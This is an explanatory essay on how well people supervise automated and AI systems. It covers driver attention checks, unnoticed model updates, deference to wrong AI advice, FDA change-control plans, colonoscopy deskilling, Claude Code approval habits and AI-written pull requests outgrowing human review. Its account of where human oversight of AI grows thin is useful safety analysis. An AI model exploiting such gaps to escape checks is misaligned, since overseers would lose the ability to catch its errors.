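A better rule might be to keep the strict checks until there is enough evidence about the new version. One driver would need about 3,000 hours without an error, or 12 years of commuting, to be 95 per cent sure that errors occur less than once in 1,000 hours. A fleet can collect that many hours quickly. At an average speed of 60 kilometres an hour, the Dutch Teslas' first 24 million kilometres took about 400,000 hours of driving, or nearly 6,000 hours a day. The manufacturer would have to count errors that drivers corrected as well as those that ended in a crash. Even then, a good average for the fleet would not prove that the car handles the commuter's own exits.

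### How strict the checks should be

People who doubt the value of strict checks have a fair point that the checks don't measure attention directly. A camera can make drivers face the road without making them think about it, and a torque sensor mostly trains them to nudge the wheel. False alarms make this worse. In the Tesla study, about half of the silent reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, as Tesla required. People who get many undeserved warnings will come to treat them as a chore.

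Strict checks may also lead drivers to evade them or stop using the automation. A driver who covers the camera or wedges something into the wheel loses the protection of the checks altogether. Switching the automation off may matter less. If other cars are like the BMW and Nissan models in which IIHS found no added safety benefit from partial automation, an annoyed driver who goes back to steering by hand gives up more comfort than safety. That could change as the automation improves.

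A better system can need less supervision, which is the argument for looser checks, and a driver in a stationary queue hardly needs to watch the road. But suppose that drivers miss every error that begins while they are looking away. If looser checks lead them to look away 25 per cent of the time instead of 10, the new version must make 60 per cent fewer errors just to keep the number of missed errors the same. Before relaxing the checks, the company would need to know how much more drivers will look away and how many fewer errors the new version makes, and Tesla's public statements include neither figure.

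A more fundamental problem with Musk's suggestion that texting could depend on the road situation is that the car would have to use its own sensors and software to judge when the driver can safely look away. In a silent failure, that judgement is wrong. The car that steered into the gore at Mountain View gave no sign of difficulty, and a check that relaxes whenever the system classifies the road as easy could relax at such a place. The new Dutch rules also vary with the situation, but only by requiring more attention during manoeuvres, so a misjudgement by the car is less dangerous to the driver.

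Field studies offer little support for relying on drivers' self-discipline. Even volunteers who knew they were being filmed did other things while the car steered. On present evidence, it is safer to keep attention checks strict and work on making them more accurate, so that they rarely alert drivers who are already attentive. It is still unclear how strict the checks should be. Manufacturers could test this by randomly assigning different thresholds to cars with the same driving software and recording how many of the car's errors drivers catch.

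## Supervising AI in medicine, software and other work

The evidence from cars may be a poor guide to how people supervise AI at work, where they often learn even less from their mistakes than drivers do. A driver who misses a steering error usually finds out within seconds, but a radiologist who agrees with a program that overlooked a tumour may not find out for years, if at all.

Many of these supervisors also review finished output instead of watching the machine in real time. A programmer can safely put off reviewing AI-written code, but may then read it too quickly or approve it unread. Checking output properly takes expertise as well as attention. Almost any driver who looks up can see that the car is leaving its lane, but a doctor can study a scan for ten minutes and still agree with an AI's wrong diagnosis.

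Updates are also harder to notice in this kind of work. When the Volvo's steering improved, the commuter could at least see the symbol stay green at an exit. But after a company replaces the model behind a diagnostic program, the screen may look the same as before, and a good answer could come from a better model or an easier case.

### Whether people notice a new model

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can detect such a replacement. They had 252 people use a facial-recognition model to look for other photographs of the people in American Civil War portraits. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the software chose at random between a 2017 model and its more accurate 2021 successor. The researchers did not reveal which model was running, but they repeatedly asked whether it was the same one as in the previous search.

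People correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. They reported a change in 57 per cent of the cases where it had changed and in 62 per cent of the cases where it hadn't. They overlooked a large drop in the number of candidates returned per search, from an average of 378 with the old model to 20 with the new one. Ordinary users, who aren't asked to look for a change, would probably notice even less.

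| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True matches that the model found in a benchmark test | 54% | 76% |
| True matches in the results that people identified | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| Matches people chose that were correct | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Wrong candidates people accepted when the results held no true match | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Although people could not tell the models apart, they spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the new one and scrolled through about 12 fewer candidates. This resembles complacency, but a list of 20 leaves much less to scroll through than a list of 378. People also accepted slightly more wrong matches, but that increase could easily be chance.

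Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement in joint performance minimal. That seems too pessimistic, because people can only identify matches that the model retrieves. If the benchmark figures hold for these searches, multiplying the first two rows of the table implies that people identified about 30 per cent of all true matches with the old model and 48 per cent with the new one. On that rough estimate, they still got most of the benefit of the new model.

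The experiment resembles an update more closely than most studies do, because the same people used both versions. But the versions alternated at random, and the participants had not spent weeks learning the old version's weaknesses.

The same researchers also followed an announced update. In April 2023 Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, added the new model alongside the old one. Ten regular users, who knew only that a "new model" was available, could switch between the two for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination of both for 19. Although they knew about the update and could compare both versions, they disagreed about what had changed. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the old one to consider a wider range of features. Some thought the old model was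 slower, although both took equally long.

People may detect a steady trend more easily than a single switch. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants saw a system's accuracy rise, fall or stay the same over several rounds, then rated how much it had changed. Compared with people who saw no change, those who saw it improve gave ratings about 1.4 standard deviations higher, while those who saw it get worse gave ratings only 0.5 standard deviations lower. People therefore seem to recognise an improvement more readily than a decline, although the ratings don't show whether they checked the system any differently.

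*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and others in which users often kept trusting a system even when an update had made it perform worse. It also describes a general tendency to assume that systems improve.

### When an adviser suddenly gets worse

Chong and colleagues ran an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with the help of an AI adviser. After the twentieth of 30 trials, the adviser's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent for one group and rose from 20 to 80 per cent for the other. Liu (2026) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*.

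In the ten trials before the adviser's accuracy fell, people in the first group ended up with a good move 70 per cent of the time. This dropped to 21 per cent in the next five trials and was 33 per cent in the last five. The first two figures are close to the adviser's accuracy, which suggests that people were mostly following its recommendations. The moves they picked before seeing any advice did not get comparably worse. Of the 48 people in this group who had done reasonably well before the change, only about four had returned to at least 90 per cent of their earlier performance by the last five trials.

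This experiment did change the system partway through, and people were slow to respond. Liu does not say whether anyone told the players about the change, which could matter a great deal. The change was also far larger than a manufacturer would normally release. An update that raised the error rate from 20 to 25 per cent would do less damage per decision, but people might take much longer to notice it.

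The group whose adviser improved is more relevant to the main question here, but Liu used it mainly as a comparison for the group whose adviser got worse. To test whether people became less vigilant, a researcher would need to compare how often they accepted the adviser's errors before and after the improvement.

How quickly people adjust probably depends on feedback. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question and adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice within a few rounds. The experiment observed how reliance changed with experience, not after an update. The paper notes that such prompt, clear feedback may be uncommon in real life.

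### Better advice and less effort

Unlike these experiments, the one in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows a better AI system leading to worse results overall. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each, for a job that D3, a research institute at Harvard, says was in software engineering. He gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm and randomly varied how good these were.

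Recruiters with the better algorithm judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one, according to the abstract published by Innovation Growth Lab. Those with the worse algorithm put in more time and effort and were less inclined to pick the recommended candidate automatically. Dell'Acqua had predicted this from a model much like that of a rational supervisor, in which better automation reduces the reward for paying attention.

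Because the recruiters were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that better advice can reduce effort enough to cancel its advantage. But it compared different people who had algorithms of different quality, so it did not observe how people respond to an update or to growing experience. A recruiter who had learned to distrust a poor algorithm might stay careful for some time after it improved. Recruiters also rarely find out that they rejected the best candidate, so they have less reason to stay alert than a driver, who could be hurt by a mistake.

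### Following wrong advice in medicine

Liu also reanalysed a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years of experience in the field judged 24 dermatology cases. They gave their own answer first, then saw an AI system's advice and gave a final answer. In the five cases where the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51 per cent in their first answers to 44 per cent in their final ones. In a similar study, 244 people judged works of art, and their accuracy on the cases with misleading advice fell from 51 to 34 per cent.

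Some of the dermatology professionals' resistance to bad advice was evidently resistance to advice in general, so their smaller drop does not necessarily show that experts supervise AI well. When they were right and the AI system was wrong, they kept their own answer 85 per cent of the time on average. But when they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the people judging art. A doctor who ignores a program completely will never follow its mistakes, but will not benefit from it either.

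These professionals would have got about half of the five cases wrong without any help, so many of their final errors probably came from the difficulty of the cases and not from complacency. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the advice probably also made them more careful. A doctor who sees the program's answer first may never form an independent opinion.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often than other doctors, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify. An update that lets a program handle more difficult cases could therefore lead doctors to defer more, even if they trust it no more than before. Another review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial in which a language model's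 wrong advice also misled physicians.

The dermatology and art studies show that supervisors miss errors. Neither study covered a model update or followed people as they gained experience, so they do not show whether supervisors would miss a larger share of errors after the model improved.

### How a medical model can change after approval

In the United States, a company may have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it significantly changes an approved medical device. That would be slow for software that its maker retrains regularly. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a company can instead get future changes authorised in advance.

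According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the company submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later release the listed updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's steps for data, training, testing, labelling, cybersecurity and deployment. A change that is not in the plan, or that cannot meet its criteria, needs a new application.

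For example, the maker of a program that marks nodules on lung scans might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it finds at least as many nodules in a fixed set of test scans. To make the program detect broken ribs as well, the maker would have to apply again.

According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), the FDA recommends in the December 2024 version of its guidance that companies state on the label that a device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users understand that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how they use it. As a company makes changes, it should also update the label to describe what it changed, how it made the change and how it will inform users. The guidance isn't binding, as Ballard Spahr points out.

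Doctors should therefore learn more about an update than the drivers of the two Volvos did. But a description of the change may not tell them how to adjust their checking. A radiologist who reads that the program now finds 94 per cent of nodules instead of 90 still doesn't know whether the 6 per cent it misses include some that the old version found. The company could reduce this problem by adding a limit on such regressions to the plan's criteria, which would apply the idea of backward compatibility to medicine. The notice must also reach the person reading the scans, who may not be the one who installs the software.

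### Losing skill without becoming complacent

A doctor who misses an error may have stopped looking carefully or may have lost some of the skill needed to spot it. Researchers can tell these apart by taking the AI system away. A doctor who had only become complacent about its output should then perform as well as before using it, while one who has lost skill should perform worse.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced a program for detecting growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the program in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

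The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures to 22.4 per cent of 648. For every 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105 fewer). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Complacency about the program's output cannot directly explain a fall in detection during procedures where the program was switched off. The doctors may have lost some skill, or they may have got used to the program directing their attention and searched less actively without it. But the researchers did not randomly choose which procedures used the program. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and three months before and after the introduction is too short to rule out a seasonal or longer trend. The review found no other study with direct evidence of a loss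 of skill. This study covered the introduction of AI and doctors' growing experience with it, not an update to a system they already used.

The difference between inattention and weaker skills affects which remedy would work after an update. If an update made the program stop marking flat growths, a doctor with weaker skills might watch the whole video attentively and still miss them. Stricter attention checks would not help that doctor, but regular practice without the program might.

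Detection programs may also help less in practice than in trials. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials suggested higher detection rates, but more recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on the benefit. Doctors may search less thoroughly when the program is running, though everyday practice differs from a trial in many other ways.

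### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI programming agent that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, users have to approve each action beforehand, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision changes as they use Claude Code more.

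People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

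Although the rise in automatic approval looks like complacency, Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent's work and intervene when something goes wrong. The interruptions support this explanation, because users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

However, interruptions would have to rise even if people only kept the same level of control, because a user who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting anything. If a turn has 20 steps and a user refuses one step in 50, they object at least once in about a third of turns. If they then switch to automatic approval and interrupt 9 per cent of turns, they are stopping the agent much less often than before. The Decoder, a news site, reads the data more sceptically than Anthropic does, and concludes that experienced users give the agent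 more freedom without intervening much more often.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of all users, 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17 per cent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are keener than average and may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start.

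However, approving every step may be weaker supervision than it appears. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading loses little oversight by switching to automatic approval, and might use the time saved to test the finished code.

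Automatic approval is therefore often sensible for work that the user can test and undo. It is much harder to defend for actions like deleting a customer database, which the user could easily interrupt too late. In a separate sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If coding is similar, a user could manually approve fewer than one action in 100 and still control the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's data do not show how many of the agent's mistakes users caught, so they do not establish whether experienced users are complacent.

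The data mainly reflect users' growing experience, but the models also changed over the same period. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic stresses that this growth was smooth across model releases. If users relaxed sharply whenever a better model came out, turn length should have jumped at those releases. But turn length also depends on the task and the agent's speed, so this is only weak evidence about how closely people watch after an update.

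Between August and December, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and the average number of times staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This drop is also hard to interpret, because staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct or may have let more of them pass.

### More code than people can read

As a second safeguard, many companies have another programmer review each proposed change, called a pull request, before it is added to the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technical chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 per cent carried the company's label for AI-written work.

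| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total than before, even though the percentages suggest that people became careless. For every 100 pull requests before, there were later 310. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

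Reviewers also don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Those labelled as AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to completion. Overload explains this better than complacency, because an improved AI system may give a reviewer three times as much to check, while a driver still supervises one car after its software improves.

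Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors, so a few prolific people may have caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a human and an AI system together closed without an explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those written by people.

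He and colleagues could not separate the effect of updates from that of growing AI use. The company gained access to three new models during the study, but its records don't show which model each programmer used, and every release coincided with a steep rise in use.

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the measure misses many kinds of defect. The automated reviews may have caught errors that people no longer looked for. But programmers only undo a change when someone has noticed a problem. Suppose 4 in 100 changes used to be faulty and people discovered half of them, so they undid 2. If 8 in 100 are now faulty and people discover only a quarter, they still undo 2, but the number of undiscovered faults has risen from 2 to 6.
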